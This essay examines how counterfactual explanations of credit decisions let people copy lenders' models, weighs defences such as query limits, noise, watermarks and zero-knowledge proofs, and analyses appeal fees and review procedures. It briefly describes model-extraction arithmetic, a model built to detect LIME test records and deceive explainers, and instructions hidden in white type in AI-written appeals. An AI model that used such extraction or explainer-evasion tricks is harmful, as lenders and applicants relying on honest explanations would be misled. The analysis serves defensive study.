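People also have to know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would have a case worker help them use their limited number of questions to the model. The what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want would return the model's estimated probability, which would make the model easier to copy. A logistic regression with 20 inputs can be reconstructed from 21 exact probabilities, so five cooperating applicants with five questions each could collect enough. If the bank returned only "approved" or "refused", it would take about 40 applicants.

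Freiesleben and colleagues also want banks to disclose how many equally good models would have decided differently. They say the bank should draw these models at random and without regard to the applicant, since it could otherwise pick models that agree with its decision. This figure also reveals a little about the bank's model. Models tend to disagree about people close to the decision boundary, so someone trying to copy the model who reads that 45 of 100 models would have approved a case learns that the boundary may be near, though not in which direction.

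### Limits on queries

The simplest technical defence is to limit how many questions each verified person can ask. In practice, the limit can apply only to extra what-if questions, because the bank must explain any new decision it makes about Marta unless it can prove that her request is abusive.

A limit on requests has to be very low to hinder copying. When Dissanayake and Dutta cut the number of requests from 200 to 100, the fidelity of their copy of a home-equity model fell from 96 to 95 percent. Oksuz and colleagues note that limits slow some attacks. Verifying identities makes it harder to spread requests over invented applicants, but not over recruited ones or a broker's real clients. Limits hurt people whose cases are hard to prove, because the fewer questions they can ask, the less likely they are to find the evidence they need.

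### Coarser and noisier answers

A bank can also give less exact answers. Suppose Marta would get the loan by paying off 3,640 euros of debt, and the bank rounds up to the next 500 and tells her 4,000. She pays off 360 euros more than necessary but still gets the loan. Someone trying to copy the model learns only that the true figure is between 3,500 and 4,000, although further answers will narrow the range.

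Dissanayake and Dutta measured how much the choice of counterfactual affects the fidelity of their model copies. The table gives their results for realistic applicants for home-equity credit.

| Counterfactual given to refused applicants | 100 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest accepted case | 95% | 96% |
| Case that changes few features | 95% | 96% |
| Case that changes only features people can change | 94% | 95% |
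| Most similar real applicant | 95% | 96% |
| Case meant to stay valid if the model changes (ROAR) | 92% | 95% |
| Case generated to resemble typical data (C-CHVAE) | 80% | 82% |

Only C-CHVAE made the model much harder to copy. Its counterfactuals often lie well inside the accepted region, so they reveal less about where the boundary runs. This can't fully explain the protection, because most of the other methods also gave counterfactuals some way inside the region and barely protected the model. The drawback is that applicants who followed C-CHVAE's counterfactuals would have to change more than they need to.

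Adding random noise is less reliable. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on image classifiers in which small disturbances to the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. If the bank draws the noise afresh for each answer, someone can also remove most of it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. If the typical error is 1,000 euros, the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by only 100 euros.

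Oksuz and colleagues also list a defence by Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), who designed logical explanations that are faithful to the model but reveal less of its decision boundary. For example, a bank might truthfully write that it refuses everyone with more than 6,000 euros of card debt and less than two years in their job, even if its real thresholds are 5,000 euros and three years. Marta could check both facts and dispute either. If she took the sentence as advice and reduced her debt to 5,900 euros, the bank would still refuse her.

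### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

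where a smaller *ε* means more privacy and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, a result that has a 10 percent chance without Marta's record has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. If *ε* is 1, the chance could rise to 27 percent.

Private training protects the people in the training data, and the same guarantee covers any explanation computed only from the privately trained model. It does not protect the model itself. If thousands of loans show that debt predicts default, the model will learn this with or without Marta's record, and someone copying the model can learn it from the model's answers. Private training also does not protect the data in Marta's own refusal letter.

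Oksuz and colleagues report that practical settings substantially reduced the accuracy of image classifiers and the quality of the explanations. Another study found that private training may move the decision boundary in ways that make advice to applicants harder to follow.

A bank can apply the method to the generator of counterfactuals instead. Ezzeddine and colleagues (2024) found that this lowered the agreement between copy and original towards the level a copier reaches without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their use to applicants. *Explanations Leak* (2026) combines differential privacy with active learning, which trains a model on fewer, carefully chosen examples, to hide who was in the training data. On recordings of brain activity, counterfactuals had raised the accuracy of an attack from 58 to 77 percent. The defence reduced the leak, with some loss of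 usefulness.

The best measured result of 2026 also concerns membership inference, not model copying. Oksuz and colleagues report that Ben Hmida and colleagues trimmed, masked and added noise to explanations of image classifiers. This cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, depending on the method, and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3 percent on average. The result doesn't show that a lender's model would be safe from copying.

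### Watermarks that expose a copy

A watermark lets the owner recognise a stolen model afterwards. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the bank slightly alters each counterfactual before sending it, so that a model trained on the altered counterfactuals will be more confident about them than about the originals. To check a suspicious model, the bank submits both versions to it and uses a statistical test to see whether the difference in confidence is larger than chance would explain.

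Guo and colleagues tested 1,800 copied models and report an average F1 score of about 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged models that were flagged correctly with the share of models trained on marked counterfactuals that the test caught. But two thirds of the models had been trained on marked counterfactuals, so flagging every model would have scored 0.80. On credit-card data with counterfactuals from C-CHVAE, the score was only 0.52. The mark survived further training of the copy, and the test still caught over 75 percent of copies after the researchers removed about 60 percent of the copies' connections.

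The mark does little harm to the bank's explanations, since on average only 1.3 percent fewer counterfactuals worked. However, to check for the mark, the bank needs access to the suspicious model's probabilities, which a rival that uses the copy in-house won't give. The test also can't show why someone made a copy, so it would flag a campaign that trained a model on donated letters to look for discrimination just as it would flag a competitor.

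### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Unlike the defences so far, which protect the bank or its customers' data, zero-knowledge proofs protect Marta from the bank. They use cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces them with the example of a citizen who proves they qualify for an income-based benefit without revealing their income. In lending, the bank gives the proof and keeps its model's weights secret.

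In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LIME explanations. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's weights but matches no other weights. With each decision it sends an explanation and a proof that it followed the agreed procedure on the committed model, so it can't use one model to decide and another to explain. LIME relies on random test records, which a bank could redraw until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to a random number in advance, the customer sends another, and the two together determine the records.

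In tests on neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a 64-processor server. The proof was 13 kilobytes long and took 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, a bank with 1,000 refusals a day would need about 25 hours of server time a day, slightly more than one such server can provide. Marta would need proof-checking software, which a consumer organisation could supply.

The system does nothing to prevent copying, since Marta still receives the decision and the explanation. It also can't show that her data are correct. A bank could still commit to a single model that, like the one Slack and colleagues built, recognises LIME's test records and treats them differently. Every proof would pass. Such a model would be harder to hide here, because Yadav and colleagues assume that the model's architecture is public.

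*ZKBoost* (2026) presents a way to prove that a model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the dataset. The method works for XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. It would make it harder for a bank to manipulate its model by hand, although the dataset could still be biased.

A proof about LIME may not be the most useful one for a challenge. Yadav and colleagues note that, in theory, the proof technique can cover any statement that a computer could check efficiently if it knew the secret. This includes the statement in Marta's letter that changing her sex and nationality left the decision the same. A bank could prove that statement while revealing almost nothing to someone trying to copy its model, but Yadav and colleagues tested the technique only on LIME.

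### When protecting the model misleads the applicant

Rounding up or stating a stricter condition withholds some information but leaves what the bank tells the applicant true, whereas adding noise can make it false. Suppose the bank adds an error to the amount of debt that applicants need to pay off, and the error is as likely to be negative as positive. About half of the applicants will then hear a figure that is too low, pay it and be refused again. Watermarks can also make an explanation false. On the home-equity data, all of C-CHVAE's original counterfactuals led to acceptance, but about 6 percent no longer did after watermarking.

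Noise also makes it harder to challenge decisions correctly. Suppose the bank's limit for the debt-to-income ratio is 36 percent, and it refuses Aisha because it recorded her ratio as 40 by mistake when it is 34. If the bank tells her the real limit, she knows that something is wrong. If noise changes the limit she is told to 33, she concludes that the refusal was right and gives up. Another applicant with a correctly recorded ratio of 38 might be told that the limit is 39 and start a hopeless dispute.

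A bank that adds noise to its explanations may break the law that requires them. The Court of Justice requires banks to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and US lenders may give as reasons only factors they actually scored. If noise reorders the reasons in a US lender's letter, the lender may have named the wrong ones. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues called the trustworthiness of differentially private explanations an open question.

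The bank could check each noisy answer against the real model and send only those that work, so that applicants never pay too little. But the check uses the exact model, so the formal privacy guarantee no longer holds unless the privacy calculation accounts for the check.

### Rules that lose little when known

A bank needs fewer of these defences if applicants can't do much harm by knowing its rule. This holds when every cheap way to raise the score also makes the applicant more likely to repay. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. She could forge a payslip, but the bank checks with the tax office and catches half of all forgeries. A caught forger loses 3, so forging would lose her 1 on average. Paying off debt costs her 0.3, so she does that instead, and if debt causes defaults, she becomes more likely to repay.

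The bank can often keep a factor and measure it differently. It checks card debt on one day a month, so an applicant can clear 4,000 euros of debt for that day. If the bank used her average balance over the year, doing this every month would lower the figure by only about 130 euros.

Factors that cause the outcome are also easier to defend in a dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues mention the common intuition that only causally relevant features should affect a decision, and Behm's complaint about the personality test relies on this intuition. But a bank has to establish what causes defaults, which it can't do from past loans alone.

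A factor that is hard to fake may also be hard to prove. Someone who is paid in cash or has several small jobs can't produce a payslip as easily as an office worker. Better-off people can therefore have an advantage in documenting their circumstances honestly as well as in gaming a rule.

A rule that nobody can game may still be worth money to a competitor, and how much depends on what gives the company its advantage. SCHUFA now publishes the points for its twelve criteria, but a rival that copies the table still lacks the payment histories of the people it wants to score.

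## Appeal procedures that withstand strategic use

An office that makes 100,000 decisions a year can't check them all twice, so it relies on the people affected to point out the wrong ones. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) uses this reasoning to explain why legal systems let disappointed parties start an appeal. These parties have information about errors that the tribunal lacks, so a second tribunal that hears only their cases can reduce mistakes at low cost.

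On this view, an appeal system should correct wrong decisions and discourage appeals against correct ones. Suppose a reviewer overturns 60 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of correct ones, and each claimant has 300 euros at stake. An appeal is worth 180 euros on average to someone with a wrong decision and 15 euros to someone with a correct one. If filing costs 5 euros, both will appeal. Shavell points out in *Reply to a Comment* (1996) that a fee can separate the two groups. In this example, a fee between 10 and 175 euros on top of the filing cost would deter only the claimants whose decisions were correct.

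This result holds only if people know whether their decision was wrong and have similar amounts at stake. With a fee of 40 euros, someone with 50 euros at stake in a wrong decision expects to gain 30 before paying the fee, so they don't appeal. Someone with 1,000 euros at stake in a correct decision expects to gain 50 before the fee, so they do.

A filter that is too strict can also harm people who never appeal. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal leads to better first decisions. An office that knows hardly anyone can afford to challenge it has less reason to be careful.

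### A refundable fee

A fee is easier on people who are right if the office returns it to everyone who wins. Adding a refundable fee *F* to the condition for filing, and leaving out any gain from delay, a person files if

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the amount at stake and *c* the cost of filing. Take a stake of 300 euros, a fee of 40 and a filing cost of 5. A claimant with a 10 percent chance expects to win 30 euros and lose 36, which makes −6 before the filing cost, so she stays out. One with a 40 percent chance expects 120 minus 24, or 96 euros, and files. Without the fee, both would have filed.

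The table adds two claimants with other amounts at stake. The last two columns give the expected gain after the filing cost.

| Chance of success | Stake | No fee | Refundable fee of €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €300 | €25 | −€11 |
| 40% | €300 | €115 | €91 |
| 50% | €40 | €15 | −€5 |
| 5% | €3,000 | €145 | €107 |

A flat fee can deter a person with a 50 percent chance of recovering 40 euros but not one with a 5 percent chance of recovering 3,000. Charging 13 percent of the disputed sum would reverse this, because the first person would risk only 5.20 euros and the second would risk 390.

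No fee can correct for what people don't know, because they decide whether to appeal based on the chance of success they think they have. If an applicant's file wrongly includes a stranger's court judgment and the refusal letter doesn't mention it, she may put her chance at 10 percent when it is closer to 90. Others know they have a good case but don't have 40 euros this month, or can't risk losing it. The office could collect the fee only after an appeal fails, which would solve the cash problem but not the fear of losing the money.

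It also matters who keeps the fees from failed appeals, because a bank that kept them would earn 40 euros each time it rejected an appeal.

### What tribunal fees did in Britain

Britain tried something close to a refundable fee. From July 2013, people paid £390 or £1,200 in total to take an employer to an employment tribunal, depending on the type of claim, and tribunals normally ordered employers who lost to reimburse the fee. One stated aim was to deter unmeritorious claims, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017).

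After the fees were introduced, the number of claims fell by 66 to 70 percent, while the improving economy would have explained a fall of only about 8 percent. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the remaining ones should have been stronger, but the government conceded that it had no evidence of this, according to a Littleton Chambers commentary on the ruling. The fees deterred small claims instead. Before the fees, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards under £3,000, compared with only 8 percent in 2015/16.

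The promise of reimbursement was weak because many employers didn't pay. The UK Supreme Court cites a study from before the fees in which, even after enforcement, 49 percent of winners received their whole award, 16 percent received part of it and 35 percent received nothing. Suppose a worker claims £500 and pays £390 in fees. If she wins, the employer owes her £890. Counting a part payment as half, she can expect to receive about £507 of that. She therefore needs a 77 percent chance of winning to break even, and few people can be that sure before they have seen the employer's evidence.

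The government had expected at least 24 percent of claimants to pay no tribunal fees and another 53 percent to pay reduced fees, but by 2016 only about 29 percent had received either kind of help. It also estimated that about 8,000 of the 83,000 people who had notified the conciliation service of a dispute in 2014/15 gave up because they couldn't afford the fees. *Sarah Bowen reviews the Supreme Court’s landmark decision* reports that the fees covered 13 percent of the tribunals' costs, while the government had expected them to cover about a third.

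The court struck down the fees in July 2017. It held that people have a right to bring arguable claims even if they eventually lose, which also limits the idea of an appeal system as a filter. In Shavell's model, by contrast, a failed appeal is only a cost.

### Charging the representatives

A fee does less harm to individuals if only the firms that file for them have to pay it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial companies, has charged such firms since April 2025, while consumers still complain for free. In the first year, paid representatives got ten free cases, then paid £250 per case and got £175 back if the complaint succeeded. Since April 2026, a £2,000 annual allowance has replaced the ten free cases, and most representatives pay only when a case closes. Legal Futures' *Case fee already reducing FOS complaints brought by law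 firms* reports that charities, family members and free advice organisations are exempt.

In the first year, when a complaint failed, the £175 went towards the financial company's case fee, reducing it from £650 to £475. The ombudsman therefore received £725 whoever won, so it had no financial interest in the outcome.

Suppose a representative keeps £300 of each successful client's compensation and spends £20 on a case. Without the charge, a complaint is worth filing if it has a 7 percent chance of success. Under the first year's terms, it needs a 57 percent chance, or 35 percent if the representative's share is £600. Like the Dutch cut in cost awards, the charge makes both speculative filing and small, reasonable claims unprofitable. Representatives told the ombudsman that they often dropped lower-value cases.

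The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reviews the first year. The figures exclude complaints about motor finance commission.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share upheld | 25% | 37% (first nine months) |
| Share abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Complaints made directly | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share upheld | 35% | 30% (first nine months) |

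The review concludes that quality has improved and that people still have access to the ombudsman. The improvement in quality seems real, but far fewer people won complaints through a representative. Applying the success rates to all complaints gives a fall from about 21,300 to 2,600. If the rates leave out abandoned and withdrawn complaints, the fall is closer to 12,000 than 19,000. The rise in direct complaints didn't make up for this, because a smaller share of those succeeded.

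Some of those clients may have settled with their bank without the ombudsman, and representatives may have hurried to file complaints before the charge began. Many complaints from the first year are still open. A higher success rate doesn't show that the system corrects more errors.

### A cheap first look

An office can also make weak appeals cheaper to handle instead of deterring them. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, proposes letting people choose between a full appeal and a short preliminary review, in which the court decides only whether to hear the case in full.

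In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs everyone involved a total of 100,000 dollars, a preliminary review costs 20,000, and overturning a decision is worth 250,000 to society. If only full appeals exist, a case needs a 40 percent chance of success to be worth hearing. If a preliminary review can sort cases into those with a 90 percent chance and those with a 10 percent chance, a case with a 30 percent chance will turn out to be promising a quarter of the time. A promising case is worth 225,000 − 100,000 = 125,000 dollars. A quarter of that is 31,250, which is more than the review costs, so the case is worth reviewing.

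With the preliminary review, cases are worth considering if they have at least a 23 percent chance of success. Above 69 percent, going straight to a full appeal is better, because the review would almost always lead to one anyway. The review therefore makes it worthwhile to consider some cases that would otherwise cost too much, and it avoids a full hearing for many that would fail.

Screening appeals briefly works only if reviewers can recognise a good case quickly. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examines 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform, 19 of which succeeded. Successful appeals took an average of 4.89 investigative steps and unsuccessful ones 2.00. If good cases tend to be complicated, a brief screening may reject them. The sample is tiny, though, and reviewers may have kept investigating because an early step had turned something up.

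### Identity checks, forms and length limits

Governments facing a surge in filings have mostly made small changes. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit response in 56 percent of their 84 cases. In 14 cases, governments added friction, meaning extra cost or effort for the person filing. In 13, they redesigned part of the service, for example by adding a way to check that a case number is genuine. In 21, they introduced AI tools, usually for a single step such as detecting forged medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether these responses worked. They expect friction to be the default because it is quick to introduce, although it deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

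Identity checks, like those the CFPB introduced this year, stop bots and invented applicants but not people who file false claims in their own names. A secure digital identity can make filing easier, since the agency can fill in information it already has, but it shuts out people who don't have one. Cruder methods exclude more people. For example, Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, which can affect everyone using a shared address in a library or office.

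An office that knows who is filing can limit filings, which stops people from appealing until they find a lenient reviewer. A limit per person penalises anyone whom several companies have treated badly, so a limit per decision is fairer. Each person would get one review of a decision as of right, and another if they have new evidence.

Structured forms and word limits address the length of submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the Irish office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information stopped taking them by email in April. People must now use a web form with a word limit or send a letter, and each appeal costs 50 euros. Staff had complained that they risked missing the argument in AI-written appeals because these could be so long.

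In the internal emails, one official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, and others worried about accessibility and people who aren't good with computers. Another admitted that the office hadn't yet seen many such appeals. The office says it helps people with disabilities and that the process remains accessible.

A form that accepts only plain text also prevents people from hiding instructions in white or tiny type, though an uploaded document could still contain them. The main risk is that a valid but complicated case won't fit the form. An office could limit the summary to one page but allow unlimited evidence, with each document linked to the point it supports. A judge handling one of the 4,000-page claims in the German social courts could then start with a one-page summary.

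mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by a British civic technology charity, suggests sorting submissions in ways that reward clarity, accuracy and concision. If an office can't deal with everything, it should say openly how it chooses. The charity mentions that the British Academy draws lots among applications that score above a cut-off, so applicants gain nothing by polishing them further. Lots are unsuitable for deciding appeals, because a person with a wrong decision is owed a correction, but an office could use them to decide which cases to hear first.

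### Fresh review and grouped claims

An employee who reviews a colleague's refusal may simply repeat it. A company finds it harder to protect its mistakes when an independent person reviews the case afresh and sees the first result only after reaching their own. Nobody misses this review if cases go to it automatically, as upheld denials do in Medicare Advantage. But it is expensive, and it gives weak claims another chance to succeed by luck.

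Clear rules for what counts as an error reduce this problem. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants in an experiment applied for school places, and some could then appeal. Participants targeted their appeals better under a strict standard than when success was probabilistic. They also considered the possibility of an appeal when they first applied, so changing the appeal procedure can change applications.

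Grouping similar claims protects reviewers from bulk filing. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 identically worded objections, which would take 500 hours to review at half an hour each. If they all dispute the land price for one district, the office can decide that question once. But it can't decide them together if they concern the condition of individual homes. In that case, it could first review a random 50, which would take 25 hours. If about ten of those were right, some 200 owners in the batch would probably have good claims, and the office would have to review the rest.

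Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed responses to public consultations in batches. Dismissing tax objections this way would do more harm, because each objection concerns one person's rights, whereas a consultation collects arguments and counts a repeated argument only once.

### Letting people test the decision

Better evidence can improve the claims people bring. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people need evidentiary rights, which entitle them to proof that a decision was wrong and not only an explanation of it. Stewart compared 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Of the cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 (93 percent) when they had obtained evidence such as the system's outputs or comparable cases, and 1 of 11 (9 percent) when they hadn't. All four who had received a detailed explanation but no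 evidence lost.

The gap overstates the effect of evidence. Stewart concedes that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, that evidence may be easier to obtain in strong cases, and that people drop cases when the evidence shows nothing wrong. The 9 percent is also very uncertain because the group without evidence had only 11 resolved cases.

Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see the resulting scores. In an invented example, an employer's system rejects a 58-year-old engineer with a score of 0.42, when the cut-off is 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, although it doesn't prove discrimination. If the employer had deleted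 that version of the model, the presumption would be in her favour.

Such testing favours people who know what to look for, so Stewart proposes that companies run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for characteristics such as sex, age and race, and that public money be used to help people with other tests.

One applicant with 50 queries could copy a logistic regression with 20 inputs, since 21 exact probabilities are enough. Stewart's argument that 50 queries are too few to copy a model, because they cover less than 1 percent of the possible decisions, is therefore much less reassuring for the simple models common in lending. If the system reported only whether the outcome had changed, which is all the standard tests need, copying the same logistic regression would take about four applicants.

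Stewart would also limit testing across applications and look for coordinated use, such as 100 applicants who submit identical sequences of changes. A consumer organisation that helps 100 people would produce the same pattern, and so would anyone who used the standard tests. For fraud detection, where open testing could help criminals, licensed representatives would test on people's behalf and face professional penalties for misusing what they learned.

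### Correcting the error for everyone

When an appeal exposes a fault that affects many people, the office can correct every affected decision without waiting for each person to complain. In the earlier example of 100 overvalued homes, only 30 owners objected, and the other 70 went on paying too much. If the 30 cases reveal a common fault, the tax office can find the other 70 in its own records. This helps people who didn't know their rights and leaves bulk filers with fewer errors to make money from. mySociety similarly argues for turning individual complaints into collective fixes.

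Correcting a fault for everyone it affected makes one successful appeal much more expensive for the institution, which then has more reason to fight the appeal or offer the claimant a private exception. If the same fault undervalued other homes, a full correction also raises their owners' tax, and those owners need a right to object as well.

Corrections need more care when they are used to train a model's next version, because false appeals can distort it. A bank can grant a successful appeal immediately but keep the case out of the training data until someone has verified it, for example by checking a payslip with the employer or waiting to see whether the borrower repays. An appeal won because the bank missed a deadline isn't evidence that the model was wrong, so it shouldn't be used as a correction.

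Until the bank has checked the honest appeals, the model keeps making the same mistake with similar applicants. The delay is longest for people whose circumstances are hard to document.

### Measuring whether a procedure works

Decision-makers usually publish an overall success rate, but that rate can rise because fewer weak claims come in or because small and uncertain claims have disappeared. Success rates by type of filer are more useful. If people who write their own appeals win 40 percent of them and one firm's clients win 5 percent, the office should look at how that firm earns its money. The office also has to report the counts behind the percentages, as the ombudsman's figures show.

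A better measure of what appeals achieve is the number of decisions the office corrected because of a proven error, divided by the number of filings. An objection that exposes a wrong land price used for 200 homes adds 200 to the count, and an appeal won because the office missed a deadline adds nothing.

Faster decisions help honest claimants and reduce what strategic claimants gain from delay. The debtor in the earlier example, whose objection suspended a repayment, saved 216 euros in interest over 18 months but would have saved only 36 euros over three. Someone whose benefit the office has wrongly stopped would get money for rent sooner. The office should therefore report the waiting time of successful claimants separately, since an average across all claims can hide their long waits when many other claims are quickly rejected.

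People with valid claims who are deterred from appealing by the procedure are the hardest to count, because they never appear in the statistics. To estimate their number, the office has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, much as the US inspector general's office reviewed a sample of insurance denials.

Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications, 760 of them wrongly. People appeal 1,000 refusals and win 400, which leaves 360 errors among the other 9,000, or 4 percent. The office then introduces a fee, and appeals fall to 300, of which 180 succeed.

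| | Before the fee | After the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 300 |
| Success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 180 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 360 | 580 |
| Error rate among refusals nobody appealed | 4% | 6% |

The success rate looks better and the workload is 70 percent smaller, but the office corrects fewer than half as many errors. Only the last two rows, which come from the sample, show the problem. A sample of 300 files is too small to distinguish 4 percent from 6 percent reliably, but 3,000 would normally be enough. Reviewing that many takes more work than the fee saved, so an office might take a large sample only when it changes the procedure. It can also train its next model on the reviewed files, which, unlike appeals, don't over-represent the people who complain most readily.
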